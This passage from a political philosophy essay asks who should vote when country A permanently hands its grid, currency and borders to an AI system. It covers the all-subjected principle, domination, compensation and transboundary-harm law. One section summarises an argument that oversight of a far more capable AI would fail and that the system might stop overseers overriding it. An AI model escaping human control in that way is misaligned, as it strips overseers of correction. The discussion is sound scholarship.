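Supporters of the all-subjected principle often recommend it as the realistic choice, since it seems to produce roughly the electorates that democracies already have. Goodin and Arrhenius dispute this. They count you as subject to a law if a court could hold you answerable for breaking it, however unlikely you are to do so. They then imagine Sweden banning online betting sites. A law that bans anyone living in Sweden from running one does not apply to a person in Australia, but a law that bans anyone anywhere from running one applies to the whole world. Even a law that bans only running such a site in Sweden can apply to an Australian who sets one up there from Australia.

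Some laws already apply worldwide. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone, anywhere, to give material support to terrorists. In Fung and Gray's volume, Goodin adds that states have long claimed the right to prosecute pirates of any nationality, and anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever the forger works. A person in C who has never held one of A's banknotes may therefore still be subject to A's law against forging them. On the all-subjected principle, everyone to whom these laws apply should have a vote on them.

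Valentini reaches a similar result with an ordinary law against theft. She reads "Don't steal on US territory" as a command to everyone in the world. Most people elsewhere will never steal anything in the United States, but neither will most Americans, and they are still subject to the law. If she is right, the principle cannot explain why an American should have a vote on that law and an Italian living in Britain should not.

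A defender can answer that this misreads the law. The law could mean that everyone in the world has a duty not to steal while in the United States, or that only people in the United States have that duty, in which case it doesn't bind an Italian in Britain until she lands there. Both readings forbid the same thefts, but they produce very different electorates. Goodin and Arrhenius agree that the second is closer to present practice, but object that a defender can't choose it for that reason when the principle is meant to justify present practice. The second reading has other odd results if it is applied to the activity a law regulates as well as the place. A Bavarian law on how to make sausages would rule only the sausage makers, so the people who eat the sausages would have no vote on it. Similarly, polluters would have a vote on pollution laws but the people who drink the water would not.

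Miller has suggested that outsiders should get a vote only once a significant proportion of a state's laws apply to them. Goodin and Arrhenius point out that there is no natural way to count laws, since a parliament can put ten duties into one act or pass ten acts with one duty each. The threshold should instead depend on how important the laws are to the people under them. But judging that requires asking how much the laws affect those people, which the all-subjected principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

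Timing is also a problem. An American boy of seventeen does not yet have to register for possible military service, but he soon will unless he dies or leaves the country. Goodin and Arrhenius ask whether that entitles him to a vote on the law now, or whether the country must vote again each time someone comes of age. In an ordinary democracy the question is not urgent, because he can help repeal the law later. A's 2.7 million children will not have that chance, so on any sensible version of the principle their claim to be counted is at least as strong as their parents'.

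### Three channels from A to its neighbours

A's referendum chooses a permanent lawmaker, and the people who belong in the electorate are those whom that lawmaker will rule. It matters little that the referendum itself does not order any foreigner to do anything, because the question of who is subject arises for votes that choose lawmakers as well as for votes on laws. The AI system would reach outsiders in three main ways.

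The clearest case is border control. The system would tell foreigners which documents to carry and where to stop, and would have guards or locked gates to enforce its decisions. It would therefore rule travellers from B and C in both senses, unless Miller is right that preventing isn't coercing. Depending on how one reads A's rules, the people ruled may be everyone who turns up at the border or everyone in the world. They were already subject to A's human officials, but the handover makes their position permanent.

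The grid and the currency are harder to classify. If the system orders engineers in B to cut their load and claims that they must obey, it is commanding them. If it can fine them for refusing, it is also coercing them. But most of what it does to B would be neither command nor coercion. It would raise the price of electricity, cut the current to a district to protect the rest of the network, or change an interest rate, without telling anyone in B to do anything.

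The small chance of a severe failure affects C but does not subject C to anyone's rule, since a risk of death is neither a command nor a threat. If C has a claim here, it must rest on something other than being ruled.

| What the AI system does | Does it coerce? | Does it command? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops or admits travellers from B and C | yes, unless preventing is not coercing | yes |
| Orders engineers in B to cut their load | if a penalty backs the order | yes, though on Beckman's view only under settled rules |
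| Changes prices, supply or interest rates in B | no | no |
| Creates a small risk of disaster in C | no | no |

These results don't match what is at stake. Outsiders have their strongest claim to a vote on border control, which seemed to be the part of the package that was most A's own business. B's patients have no claim to a vote on ordinary decisions about the power supply to B's hospitals, even though that supply matters far more to B.

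One can defend this by distinguishing coercion, which bends a person's will, from other effects, which reduce her options. Valentini describes this distinction, though she doubts how much depends on it. A higher electricity bill leaves someone in B with less money, but she still makes her own decisions, as she would after a drought or a shift in world prices. If every loss of options counted as being ruled, the all-subjected principle would become the all-affected principle and have the same problems.

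But a ruler can get around this line too easily. Suppose A wants B's factories to stop work at night. It could have the system order them to close, in which case their owners would be its subjects and could claim a vote. Or it could have the system cut off their electricity every night. The factories would close either way, but the power cut would leave the owners less choice, because they could disobey an order but couldn't run their machines without power. On this theory, a ruler that could replace all its commands with physical measures like this would have no subjects, however tightly it controlled people's lives. A drought is different because nobody aims it at anyone or adjusts it when people find a way around it.

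So it seems wrong to say that the second channel merely affects people in B, at least where the system can single out individuals and keep changing their circumstances to get a result. But it would be just as wrong to call every price change a command.

B might also complain that A is changing terms B had relied on. Valentini, an Italian living in Britain in 2016, minded being excluded from that year's referendum on leaving the European Union more than being excluded from the American presidential election, though she thought the American result would affect her more. She attributes this to having moved to Britain on certain terms, which the British then set about changing without her. B could make a similar complaint if it built its hospitals and savings around a grid and a currency run by answerable people. As Valentini admits, the argument depends on what the terms really were, and each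 country in the Union had always been free to leave. B's case is likewise weaker if its agreement with A allowed either side to change operators at will.

### Domination

A person can be dominated without being commanded or coerced. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit and other theorists in the republican tradition treat domination as the opposite of freedom. Their traditional example is a slave whose kind master gives him no orders. The slave may live comfortably, but only because his master allows it. A state does interfere with its citizens, but Pettit argues that it doesn't dominate them if they share control over it equally.

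On this view, B only needs to show that the AI system can cut off its electricity and that nobody in B can stop it, even if the system has never commanded anyone. People in B would have reason to watch what they said and did in case the system cut off their power in response.

A could object that B was already in this position, since A's human operators could also have cut the power. The objection has some force, but those operators had superiors who wanted B's trade and feared its retaliation, and B could bargain with them. B was not dominated before the handover if those checks were strong, and even if they were weak, the handover removes the little protection B had.

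Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such checks depend on rulers and ruled having roughly equal mental powers, which theorists have taken for granted. He considers a superintelligent system with authority over one limited field. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can legally override or dismiss the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. These terms are much more cautious than A's, which include no way to reverse the handover.

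Rost's comparison with central banks fits A's currency well. A central bank publishes its minutes, explains itself to legislators, and has governors whom politicians can replace. If the minutes are obscure, questions from legislators or a new appointment can make up for it. But all three checks rely on overseers who can judge for themselves whether the bank is doing well. Rost expects the checks to fail together if the system is so far beyond its overseers that they can't judge its performance. They would still have the legal power to override it, but they wouldn't know when to use that power, and the system might be able to stop them. He thinks better institutions can't fully solve this, because no existing theory explains what it would mean to contest the decisions of such a ruler.

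He considers the objection that this conclusion is circular because he judges a ruler beyond human understanding by standards that require human understanding. He replies that the same standards give varied results for human institutions. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while a secret sentencing algorithm partly fails the one for legitimacy. This shows that the standards can be met, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because the conclusion still follows mostly from how the case is defined. The argument does support a useful conditional claim, that if the gap in ability is that wide, formal rights of oversight won't prevent domination.

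The gap may not be that wide in A. A program that balances a grid could be simple enough for engineers in B to understand completely, but understanding it gives them no control over it if nobody is allowed to switch it off. A permanent handover can leave people without control even if the system is no cleverer than they are, and so can a revocable handover to a superintelligent system.

### Are A's own voters any better off?

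Once the handover is complete, A's voters can't dismiss the system any more than B's can. In Pettit's view, continuing control is what prevents domination, and a vote cast years ago does not provide it. Someone who willingly sells herself into slavery still has a master. The 6 million people in A who voted yes may have given up their right to complain, but they are as exposed to the system's power as anyone in B. The 4 million who voted no, and the children who had no vote, didn't even choose the handover.

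The two countries still differ because only A could have refused to hand over control. A also wrote the system's instructions, and may have told it to protect A's supply first in a shortage. So A cannot answer B's complaint by pointing out that A's own people are now equally powerless, because a majority of them chose that for both countries.

The argument from domination also implies that B should ask for the grid to stay under control that both peoples share, rather than for a larger electorate. If A, B and C all voted and passed the handover with 57%, 100 million voters would have helped choose a system that most of them could never again control. Letting B decide for both countries would not prevent domination either, since its larger electorate could dominate A. The argument therefore counts against any permanent handover, whoever votes for it.

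It has limits as a guide to who should vote. Any country with a large army could interfere with its neighbours, but few people think this gives the neighbours a right to vote in its elections. It also fits C badly. If the severe failure would be an accident, such as a fault that spreads through the network, C is in danger but not dominated, because nobody has the power to interfere with it at will. C would also be dominated if the system could cause the failure deliberately or threaten to.

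### The locked apartment and the classroom

Valentini thinks the all-subjected principle fails as a general rule even within a single country. If you insist on entering her apartment, she or the police may force you to stay out, but nobody thinks you should get a vote on whether she locks the door. Likewise, a teacher claims authority over her pupils when she sets an exam or tells them to stay in their seats, and that authority doesn't depend on whether they voted for it.

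Defenders can reply that someone other than the owner makes the law of trespass. You and she both live under it, and in a democracy you can both vote to change it. The police who remove you answer to a court. Her power to keep you out is therefore controlled, and she does not dominate you by using it. A and the foreigners at its border share no common legislature, so A cannot simply rely on this example. The example fits the grid even less well. If the fuse box for the whole building were inside her apartment, her right to lock the door would not give her the right to decide when the neighbours had light.

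Valentini anticipates part of this reply. She asks why coercion in particular should require a vote, when losing options can damage a person's autonomy just as badly. She also doubts that voting preserves the losers' autonomy, since the majority then coerces them in the name of something they still think is mistaken. Taking part may express their equal standing and give them a sense that the institutions are theirs, but those benefits compete with others, such as stability and respect for rights.

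The first answer weakens the coercion version of the principle but helps B's case, because B's main complaint is about options. The second lowers what anyone can expect from a joint vote. It is hard to see how opponents of the handover in B would have imposed the power cuts on themselves by voting and losing.

The classroom is an easier case for defenders. The teacher's authority serves the pupils' education and covers little else. Parents and inspectors can challenge her, and the pupils eventually grow up and can vote on how schools work. An AI system with permanent power over adults would satisfy none of these conditions. Even if the system knew as much more than its subjects as a teacher knows than her pupils, that knowledge would not give it the right to rule, just as a doctor who knows what her neighbour should eat has no authority over his diet. The American philosopher David Estlund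 calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

These replies defend a weaker version of the original principle. People ruled by a decision have a strong claim to share in making it, as Beckman's presumption allows, but a limited and accountable power can sometimes be justified without their votes. Their claim is hardest to set aside when the power is permanent and unaccountable.

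### AI systems as voters

An AI system might someday have a claim to belong to a demos. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle rules this out merely because the system is artificial. A law that regulates a system's use affects the system in some sense, but a law on disinfectant also affects viruses, and that gives them no claim to a vote. The system's interests or standing would also have to matter politically, perhaps because it is conscious or can suffer, and it would need the capacity for political judgement or intentional political action. They think it uncertain whether any AI system will ever meet both conditions. Even if A's system did, an equal vote would give it one voice among 10 million, not the right to run the grid by itself. If it could make copies of itself that also qualified, its share of A's electorate might soon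 exceed everyone else's. Giving it a vote in A would also not help B's people, who would still have no vote there and would still live under a power they could not control.

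## Theoretical arguments for letting the polity decide alone

A's voters could accept that the handover affects B, and even that the AI system would rule some of B's people, and still insist that the decision is theirs. Nearly everything a country does has effects abroad. If those effects entitled foreigners to a share in every decision, no people could govern itself, and B would lose its independence along with A. Theorists who find this argument persuasive disagree about what makes a group the right one to decide and how far its right extends.

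### People who already belong together

The best argument for the affinity principle is that solidarity makes people willing to accept losing a vote. Democracy requires the losers to obey laws they opposed, and no country has enough police to force them all. Miller argues that people comply out of respect for fellow members, whom they expect to comply in turn, and that solidarity also makes majorities hesitate to impose policies that would split the group. Song adds that self-interest can explain why people pay for insurance against their own bad luck, but not why comfortable people pay for food stamps and housing subsidies. A's 4 million no voters might therefore accept defeat by their compatriots but not by strangers in C.

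Nationalists and democrats both justify political power by saying that a people is ruling itself. Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and Its Kin*, objects that both theories refer back to the people who live under that power, and that combining the theories doesn't settle who belongs to that people. If a woman near country A's border asks whether she belongs to A's people, telling her that A's people will decide doesn't answer her question.

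Valentini thinks affinity is irrelevant in principle to who should have a say, but can show where democratic institutions are likely to work, because they need some trust, common interests and mutual understanding. If she is right, A's shared culture is evidence that a joint vote with B might go badly, but it does not show that B has no claim. Theorists disagree about whether solidarity needs a shared culture or can grow as people cooperate. If it can grow, forty years of sharing a grid and a currency may have given A and B a good deal of it, which could favour a joint vote.

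### The state as the home of political equality

Song defends a bounded demos on the basis of political equality rather than nationality. In her view, this equality requires more than an equal right to vote. People also need a real opportunity to influence decisions, which depends on their money, knowledge and motivation to take part. She argues that the territorial state can best secure political equality because it defines and enforces people's rights, its institutions last long enough for citizens to learn to trust one another, and its representatives know in advance whom they must answer to.

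An electorate made up of everyone affected or coerced would have none of these advantages, because it would change with each decision. Song expects most political argument would then be about who may vote, and little about the policy. Leaving the matter to experts wouldn't help, because, as Theuns points out in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, turning any such test of membership into policy is itself a political act and only postpones the dispute about legitimacy. In the worked case, an official who decided how small a risk counts as affecting C would in effect decide the referendum.

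Song also rejects a single world state, which would at least have a fixed electorate. She cites Immanuel Kant's warning that it would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, and adds that each person's voice would count for less than in any existing country.

Song's evidence about size is weaker than her argument about stability. Turnout is highest in tiny countries such as Malta, but she reports that the real difference is between very small countries and all the rest. This is little evidence that an electorate of 40 million would work worse than A's 10 million. Other studies find that larger countries are, if anything, more democratic. Song distrusts the index used in some of them, which rates Switzerland fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote.

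On Song's view, then, A was right to hold the referendum among its own citizens. She thinks states can still take outsiders into account by limiting themselves through treaties, giving each other's representatives seats in their parliaments, or bringing together randomly chosen citizens from both sides of a border to deliberate. But these measures work only while A's parliament can act on what it hears, which a permanent handover would prevent.

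Song's reasons for favouring the state also count against letting it permanently hand control to AI. A state that has permanently given up control of its grid, currency and borders can't enforce its citizens' rights in those areas, and its representatives have no decisions there to answer for. Her argument supports A's right to decide alone as long as A remains the kind of state she describes.

### Who decides, for whom and about what

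Song starts from existing states. Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks this lumps together very different arrangements, since federations, cities and regional organisations each divide authority differently. He holds that theorists should settle at the same time who belongs to a political community, what it may decide and where its decisions apply. Perry reaches this view from the all-affected principle, while Miller, who rejects that principle as a general solution, says much the same about constituency, domain and scope.

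Miller's ideal is a group of people who make decisions for the area where only they live, on matters that are properly theirs. Oxford City Council can decide how to collect the city's rubbish but not how to run its health service, and few people think this makes Oxford undemocratic. If the group, the area and the matters don't match, one can change who votes, where the decision applies or what is on the agenda. So a complaint from outsiders doesn't always call for more voters.

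A's ballot looks quite different if one takes its parts separately. A's own voters are a plausible constituency for border control, but the grid and the currency serve two countries and only one of them voted. There are at least four ways to correct this:

- A and B could set up a joint body to run the grid and the currency.
- They could separate the two systems, so that A's choice applied only to A.
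- A could take both items off its ballot.
- The two countries could merge, which Miller considers where neither of two units can decide anything without serious repercussions for the other.

Voters in a joint referendum on the grid would probably reject the AI system, whereas separate grids would let A adopt one and B refuse. Miller's approach also suggests a way to deal with the engineers in B whom the system orders to cut their load. He says that states should mostly stop making laws that reach foreigners abroad and rely on reciprocal agreements instead. Likewise, A could instruct the system to stop giving orders in B, and the engineers would then need no vote in A.

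Miller also argues that new voters may change nothing if they are a minority in the enlarged electorate, and their demands may even harden the majority against them. B's voters would instead outnumber A's. Miller thinks equal influence requires people to share enough interests that the same majority doesn't win every time. If A and B voted along national lines on every question about the grid, A's people would always lose. An agreement that prevented either government from changing the grid's operator alone would protect both sides better. Miller accepts that such agreements can be legitimate even though no common electorate made them.

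C fits none of this very well. It shares no institutions with A, and 100 million people who vote together once and never decide anything else together are far from the stable body Miller has in mind. Yet redrawing A's domain cannot keep a severe failure from reaching C. In general, Miller thinks affected outsiders can demand that A give their interests due consideration. *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle*, another chapter in Fung and Gray's volume, gives a reason to think this falls short of democracy. A benevolent monarch may consider his subjects' interests and let them plead their case, but they still have no power over his decisions.

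Miller's approach is more useful than a single principle because it shows that a vote in A alone can be the right way to decide one part of the package but not another. However, it doesn't rank the remedies. A will want to separate the grids, B may want a joint body, and both can cite Miller in support.

### Two votes in 2016

Valentini doubts that anyone will find a general rule for choosing among such answers. She distinguishes who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. If Marc is giving money to charity, the choice of charity should be his, because the money is his and because the point of charity is that people give freely. He should consider how much good each charity does, but that doesn't give the people who would benefit a vote. Setting an exam and hiring a lecturer call for other procedures because they serve other purposes. In her view,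 the all-affected principle is mostly about how to decide, specifically whose interests decision makers should consider, and even there it doesn't always hold.

Her main test compares two votes in 2016 from which she was excluded as an Italian living in Britain. She treats her stronger resentment over the Brexit referendum as provisional evidence and asks what could explain it.

| Possible explanation | Brexit referendum | US presidential election | Does it explain her reaction? |
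|---|---|---|---|
| How much the result affected her | less, since she could move away | more, since nobody could escape it | no, it predicts the reverse |
| Whether the country's laws ruled her | yes | yes, some of them | no, the difference is too small |
| Affinity with the country | strong | weaker | only in part |
| Whether the country could have included people like her | easily | hardly at all | yes |
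| Whether the vote changed terms she relied on | arguably | no | yes |

She reasoned that she had less at stake in Britain because she could go back to the continent if the country did badly, and she did eventually move to Germany. She could not escape an American president's climate policy or wars by moving. Being subject to the law doesn't separate the cases either. British law was more likely to affect her daily life, but that is a difference in how much it affected her, and she had already concluded that the American vote would affect her more.

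Of the three principles, affinity comes closest to explaining why the exclusion hurt, because she identified with Britain much more than with the United States. But she had no complaint about being unable to vote in Britain's general elections, though her affinity was just as strong then. Her different reaction must have had something to do with the question on the ballot.

She suggests that Britain could easily have let long-term residents from the European Union vote, whereas an American election open to everyone it affects would be unworkable in a world of separate states. She also suggests that the referendum threatened EU rights she had relied on, and compares this to amending a contract, where either every party takes part or the absent parties' rights and duties stay the same.

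Valentini thinks the changed terms explain the grievance of people like her better than the idea that long residence had earned them a vote. She says that most of them could have become citizens, and that many hadn't bothered precisely because membership of the Union protected them.

The comparison works well against the view that one principle explains every such complaint. Her positive explanation is less secure. It relies heavily on one group's reactions, and the argument from feasibility proves less than it might seem to. If the United States couldn't hold a worldwide election, it didn't wrong her by failing to hold one, but it might still have wronged her by ignoring her interests in some way it could have avoided.

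In the worked case, her two considerations favour B over C. B is one neighbouring country with its own electoral roll, so A could easily include it in a joint ballot. B also had an arrangement with A, and under the contract rule A must either get B's agreement or leave B's position as it was. C had no arrangement with A. If A wrongs C, it does so by exposing C's people to a risk of death, which would be just as bad if the two countries had never dealt with each other.

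### Governing yourselves without injuring others

Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, thinks theorists have spent too much effort on who decides and too little on what anyone may decide. In his view, democracy is about people acting together, so having interests at stake doesn't by itself entitle someone to a vote. A baby, for example, has interests but can't yet take part in collective action. He argues that any set of people may manage their common affairs for mutual benefit, and that which set does so is arbitrary from a democratic point of view. But a group may not impose harmful side effects on outsiders, just as an individual may run her own life only if she doesn't injure others. The franchise needs to be extended only if such injuries can't be avoided.

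Saunders applies similar reasoning to Scotland's 2014 independence referendum. Many people argued that the rest of the United Kingdom should vote too, because Scottish independence would affect it. In *Scottish independence and the all-affected interests principle* (2012), Saunders replies that this argument, applied consistently, would also give the vote to many people outside the United Kingdom. He also compares the referendum to a divorce. One spouse's decision to leave may devastate the other, but we don't usually think the other must consent. In *The Scottish independence referendum need not include the rest of the UK* (2013), he concludes that the result could be legitimate without votes from the rest of the United Kingdom.

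The divorce comparison only partly supports A. If A wanted to leave the shared grid and currency, B might suffer and still have no right to stop it, provided A divided the assets fairly and gave reasonable notice. But A is staying, like a husband who remains in the marriage and gives a stranger permanent control of the joint bank account. His wife can object to that even if she could not have objected to a divorce.

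### Authority at home and permission abroad

Saunders's position helps to show how a vote can bind A's citizens without excusing anything A does to B. Suppose ten friends own a house that shares a wall with the house next door. They vote six to four to knock the wall down and enlarge the kitchen. The four who lost may have to pay their share of the builder's bill, because they agreed to settle such matters by voting and have won other votes. But the neighbour, whose roof rests on the wall, has as much right to object as she had before the vote, and would have as much even if all ten friends had voted yes.

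The friends could not authorise the builder to remove her roof's support because they had no right to remove it themselves. A's referendum is limited in the same way. It might require A's citizens to pay for the AI system and follow its instructions, because they share the institutions that produced the decision, had an equal vote and benefit from other people's obedience when they win. None of this is true of B's people, so if the system later cuts off a hospital in B, A can't defend the act by citing the 6 million yes votes.

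In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin (2025) argues that a state's democratic legitimacy is an internal matter, settled with reference to its own citizens alone. Otherwise, he thinks, the question of whether a government is legitimate would never be settled. A could use this view to answer critics who say its referendum was not properly democratic. But if legitimacy concerns only A's own citizens, A can't also use the vote to answer objections from outsiders, because the vote doesn't determine what A may do to B.

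Governments have rights no private person has, such as the right to tax, but those rights apply to people who live under their institutions. A has a better defence if it disputes what B is entitled to. If A has been selling B its surplus electricity under a contract that ends next year, it may stop selling. If the two countries built the grid together, or B's hospitals have no other supply because A promised to provide one, cutting them off is much more like removing the wall. The referendum doesn't settle which of these descriptions is correct.

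### Compensation, insurance and exit

Suppose the handover would save A $5 billion a year and cost B $2 billion in higher bills. A could pay B $2 billion and still be $3 billion better off. If higher bills were B's only loss and B's government accepted the offer, it would be hard to see what complaint remained. B's agreement matters because if A chose the figure and simply sent the money, it would be forcing B to sell something at a price A had set.

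The compensation must also reach B and keep its value. A and B use the same currency, which the AI system would control, so the system could make the payment worthless by printing money. B should therefore ask for a lump sum in another currency, paid in advance and held by a third party. Even then, the money would compensate people for expensive electricity but not for deaths in a hospital without power, and it would not let B dismiss the operator.

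Insurance has a further problem when the harm is very large. On the earlier assumptions, C faces a one in a thousand chance of a failure that would kill 6 million of its voters. If an insurer promised $5 million for each death, the expected cost would be $30 billion, which A might be able to afford. But if the failure happened, the insurer would owe $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses don't burn down at the same time. No company could pay for 6 million deaths at once, and the people the insurance was meant to protect would be dead. Requiring insurance might still be useful, since A's voters would learn something about the plan if an insurer refused to quote a price.

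A right of exit would do more for B, provided B could use it. B would need its own power stations and currency before the handover, which might take ten years and cost more than it could afford. If A waited and paid a fair share, the system's control of A's grid would become much more A's own business, and B would no longer depend on a power it couldn't control. Telling individuals in B that they can move elsewhere is a much worse offer. Valentini could leave Britain fairly easily because, as she says, she was in a privileged position, but a dialysis patient in B doesn't have that advantage.

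Her example also shows that exit doesn't remove every complaint. She left but still thought the vote was unfair in some way. Similarly, if B had to abandon a grid it helped to build, it would be safe from the system but could still say that A had broken their agreement. C cannot exit, because the failure would reach it whether or not it dealt with A.

### Risks that A cannot contain

Under Saunders's exception, the franchise must grow if injuries can't be avoided. This seems to fit C, whose people should perhaps vote if A can't contain the risk, but whether the exception applies depends on what A is unable to avoid.

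It might mean that A can't carry out this plan without injuring outsiders. A polluting factory would then be enough to trigger it. The ban on harming neighbours would be rather weak, because A could escape it by choosing projects that were bound to harm them, as long as A let them vote. C's 60 million voters could also help approve a plan that did most of its damage in B.

The exception makes more sense where every option injures someone. Suppose two countries share a river that is about to flood, and the only choice is which bank to open. Neither can confine the harm to its own territory, so telling both to avoid harming outsiders would be useless, and a joint decision seems fairer. A isn't in that position if it can keep its human operators or give the AI system a contract that A can cancel. The ordinary rule then applies, and A may not go ahead on its own vote alone. If the old grid were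 about to fail and kill people in B, the case for a joint decision would be much stronger.

This assumes that exposing people to a risk counts as injuring them. Some risks must count before they cause harm, or the ban would apply only after the disaster. But if every risk counted, A couldn't let its airliners fly over B, and self-government would be impossible, so a line has to be drawn somewhere. Ordinary risks between neighbours are usually small and roughly mutual, and governments can reduce them as they learn more. Here C would bear a risk with an expected toll of 6,000 deaths without imposing a comparable one on A. If the handover left nobody able to change how the system ran, the risk also couldn't be reduced later. It seems reasonable to count such a risk as an injury, though people who agree about that may still disagree about where the line falls.

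A majority in C favours the plan, which complicates matters. If C's government signed a treaty after a fair vote there, C's complaint would be much weaker. The treaty would do nothing for B, and the 18 million people in C who voted against the plan would still face its risk.

### A decision that ends self-government

The limits on A's right discussed so far come from B and C. There may be another that would apply even if A had no neighbours. A claims the right to decide alone because its people should govern themselves, but a permanent handover would end their self-government in the areas it covers.

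John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859). We usually let a person make her own choices, even bad ones, because we value her freedom. If she sells herself into slavery, she gives up all further use of that freedom, so valuing it no longer gives us a reason to defer to her choice. Saunders's account of democracy can be extended in the same way. If democracy matters because people act together, it is odd for democracy to protect a vote that permanently ends their ability to act together on their money, power or borders.

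Miller's remarks on equal influence make the problem more precise. In a single vote the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing, so influence becomes roughly equal only over a series of decisions. Suppose A holds ten votes that each split 60 to 40, and everyone's chance of being in the majority is independent from one vote to the next. A voter's chance of losing all ten is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about one in 10,000, so only about 1,000 of A's 10 million voters would never win. Real voters are less evenly mixed, but the example shows why losers can reasonably accept a defeat. A permanent handover is the last vote on the matters it covers, so the 4 million who lose it have no later chance to win.

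The argument removes one of A's defences, the claim that the handover is purely its own business, but it doesn't give B a right to govern A in A's place. Any grounds B has for stopping the handover must come from what the handover would do to B.

### Constitutions, treaties and mergers

A's voters can reply that peoples have always bound themselves. Constitutions last for centuries and are hard to amend, treaties commit governments that haven't yet been elected, and countries have merged and ceased to exist. If all this is compatible with self-government, A's voters may ask why they alone can't make a lasting commitment, especially if they have seen elected politicians ruin the currency three times.

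Constitutions are the easiest of these to distinguish from a handover, because most include an amendment procedure, and the judges and officials who apply them can be replaced. Some contain permanent clauses, such as the one in Germany's Basic Law that forbids any amendment abolishing its democratic principles. That clause restricts German voters in order to keep them in power. A clause that permanently removed their power would do the opposite, even if the same majority adopted it by the same procedure.

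A can make a better argument by drawing on Valentini's discussion of constitutional courts. Unelected judges who strike down laws take power away from elected representatives, but she thinks this can be justified if it protects rights, equality and stability better than the available alternatives. A could say the same of an AI system that managed the currency well. But her approach requires A to compare the permanent handover with every feasible alternative, including a system that does the same work under a contract A can end. The permanent handover has an advantage only if the power to end the contract is itself dangerous, for instance because politicians would use it to print money before elections. Even then, A could keep the power and guard against its misuse by requiring a large majority, or two votes five years apart, to end the contract.

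Treaties usually allow withdrawal, as Britain showed by leaving the European Union. Mergers are harder to dismiss, because a people that joins another may lose the power to leave by its own decision. The union of Scotland and England in 1707 was meant to be permanent. But the Scots sent members to the common parliament, and three centuries later they held a referendum on leaving, with that parliament's agreement. In a merger, people give up sole control of their own affairs in return for a share in a larger government, whereas A's plan would leave them with no share in any government.

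Newfoundland came closer to what A proposes. In 1934 it was a self-governing dominion, nearly bankrupt, and it replaced its elected government with a commission appointed by London. A could cite this as a precedent for handing over a grid, but the commission was meant to last only until Newfoundland could support itself again, and in 1948 its voters chose to join Canada. A commission that could not be removed would have denied them that choice, and the debts of 1934 would have been a very poor reason for doing so.

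These examples suggest that the argument from irreversibility varies in strength. It has little force against a handover that a later majority could undo with reasonable effort, and much more force against one that nobody could ever undo. It is also weaker if the alternative would end A's self-government anyway. If A faced conquest or the collapse of its state, its people might reasonably prefer a permanent AI administrator, just as someone might accept lifelong confinement to escape being killed. They would need to show that the danger was real and that no temporary arrangement would deal with it.

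## Law on decisions that put other countries at risk

International law has a rough counterpart to Saunders's rule that a group may run its own affairs but not injure outsiders. For about a century, governments have argued over smoke, rivers and reactors near their borders, and courts have had to work out what a state owes its neighbours when its lawful activities at home endanger them. Most of these disputes concerned the environment, so applying the results to an AI system takes some argument, but they are the best guide to what B could legally demand from A.

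### Treaties and third states

B's claim that A's vote cannot bind it resembles a rule about treaties. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Under Article 35, the state must accept any duty expressly in writing. *Article 34*, a chapter in a commentary on the convention, bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states.

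If A and C signed a treaty that put B's engineers under the AI system's orders, the engineers would have no duty to obey it, because B never agreed. A's referendum isn't a treaty, so Article 34 does not apply to it directly, but the reason for the rule still applies. If two governments cannot impose duties on a third by treaty, one country's voters can hardly do so alone.

However, the rule only covers duties and rights, so it stops A from binding B but not from affecting it. If A and C agreed to buy electricity only from each other, B's power companies might go bankrupt even though B had acquired no duties. The rule also has an exception in Article 38 (reproduced in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human rights institute). A treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty once it becomes custom, the unwritten law that states follow because they accept it as binding. This exception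 may help B, because A cannot escape a customary duty to prevent harm by refusing to sign treaties about it.

### Fumes from a Canadian smelter

That duty goes back to a dispute over a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes drifted south and damaged land in Washington State. In 1935, Canada and the United States agreed to submit the dispute to three arbitrators, whom Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952) lists as an American, a Canadian and a Belgian. In 1938 they awarded $78,000 for damage done between 1932 and 1937. In 1941, according to the text quoted by InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law, they ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

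The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a company ran the smelter. It required the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington, but did not close it or give Americans any part in running it. This remedy is close to what Saunders would recommend.

The rule is less useful to C because it depends on strong evidence of an injury, and a disaster may kill C's people before anyone can collect such evidence. Later law addressed this problem by adding duties that apply before damage occurs.

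### Two pulp mills on a shared river

The International Court of Justice (2010), the principal court of the United Nations, examined those duties in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, which share the River Uruguay. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint commission of any planned works that might significantly damage the other. The other country then had 180 days to respond. If it objected, the two had another 180 days to negotiate.

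Uruguay approved two pulp mills without following this procedure. It authorised the first on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the environmental assessment about a month later. In February 2005 it authorised the second, which the Finnish company Botnia was to build at Fray Bentos, but it only began to send the file that August. Uruguay pointed out that the companies had told the commission about the mills themselves, but the court held that the duty to inform belonged to the state and that information from a company could not fulfil it.

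Uruguay had also relied on its own environmental legislation. The court answered by citing Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, under which a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. By the same rule, A couldn't use its referendum, however large the majority, to excuse breaking an agreement with B about the grid.

The court went beyond the 1975 treaty on one point. It observed that so many states had accepted environmental impact assessments that general international law may now require one wherever an industrial project risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, considers this contribution very important and adds that the court linked notifying neighbours to the customary duty to prevent harm. Each state may decide what its assessment contains, but must complete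 it before the project begins and then monitor the effects for as long as necessary.

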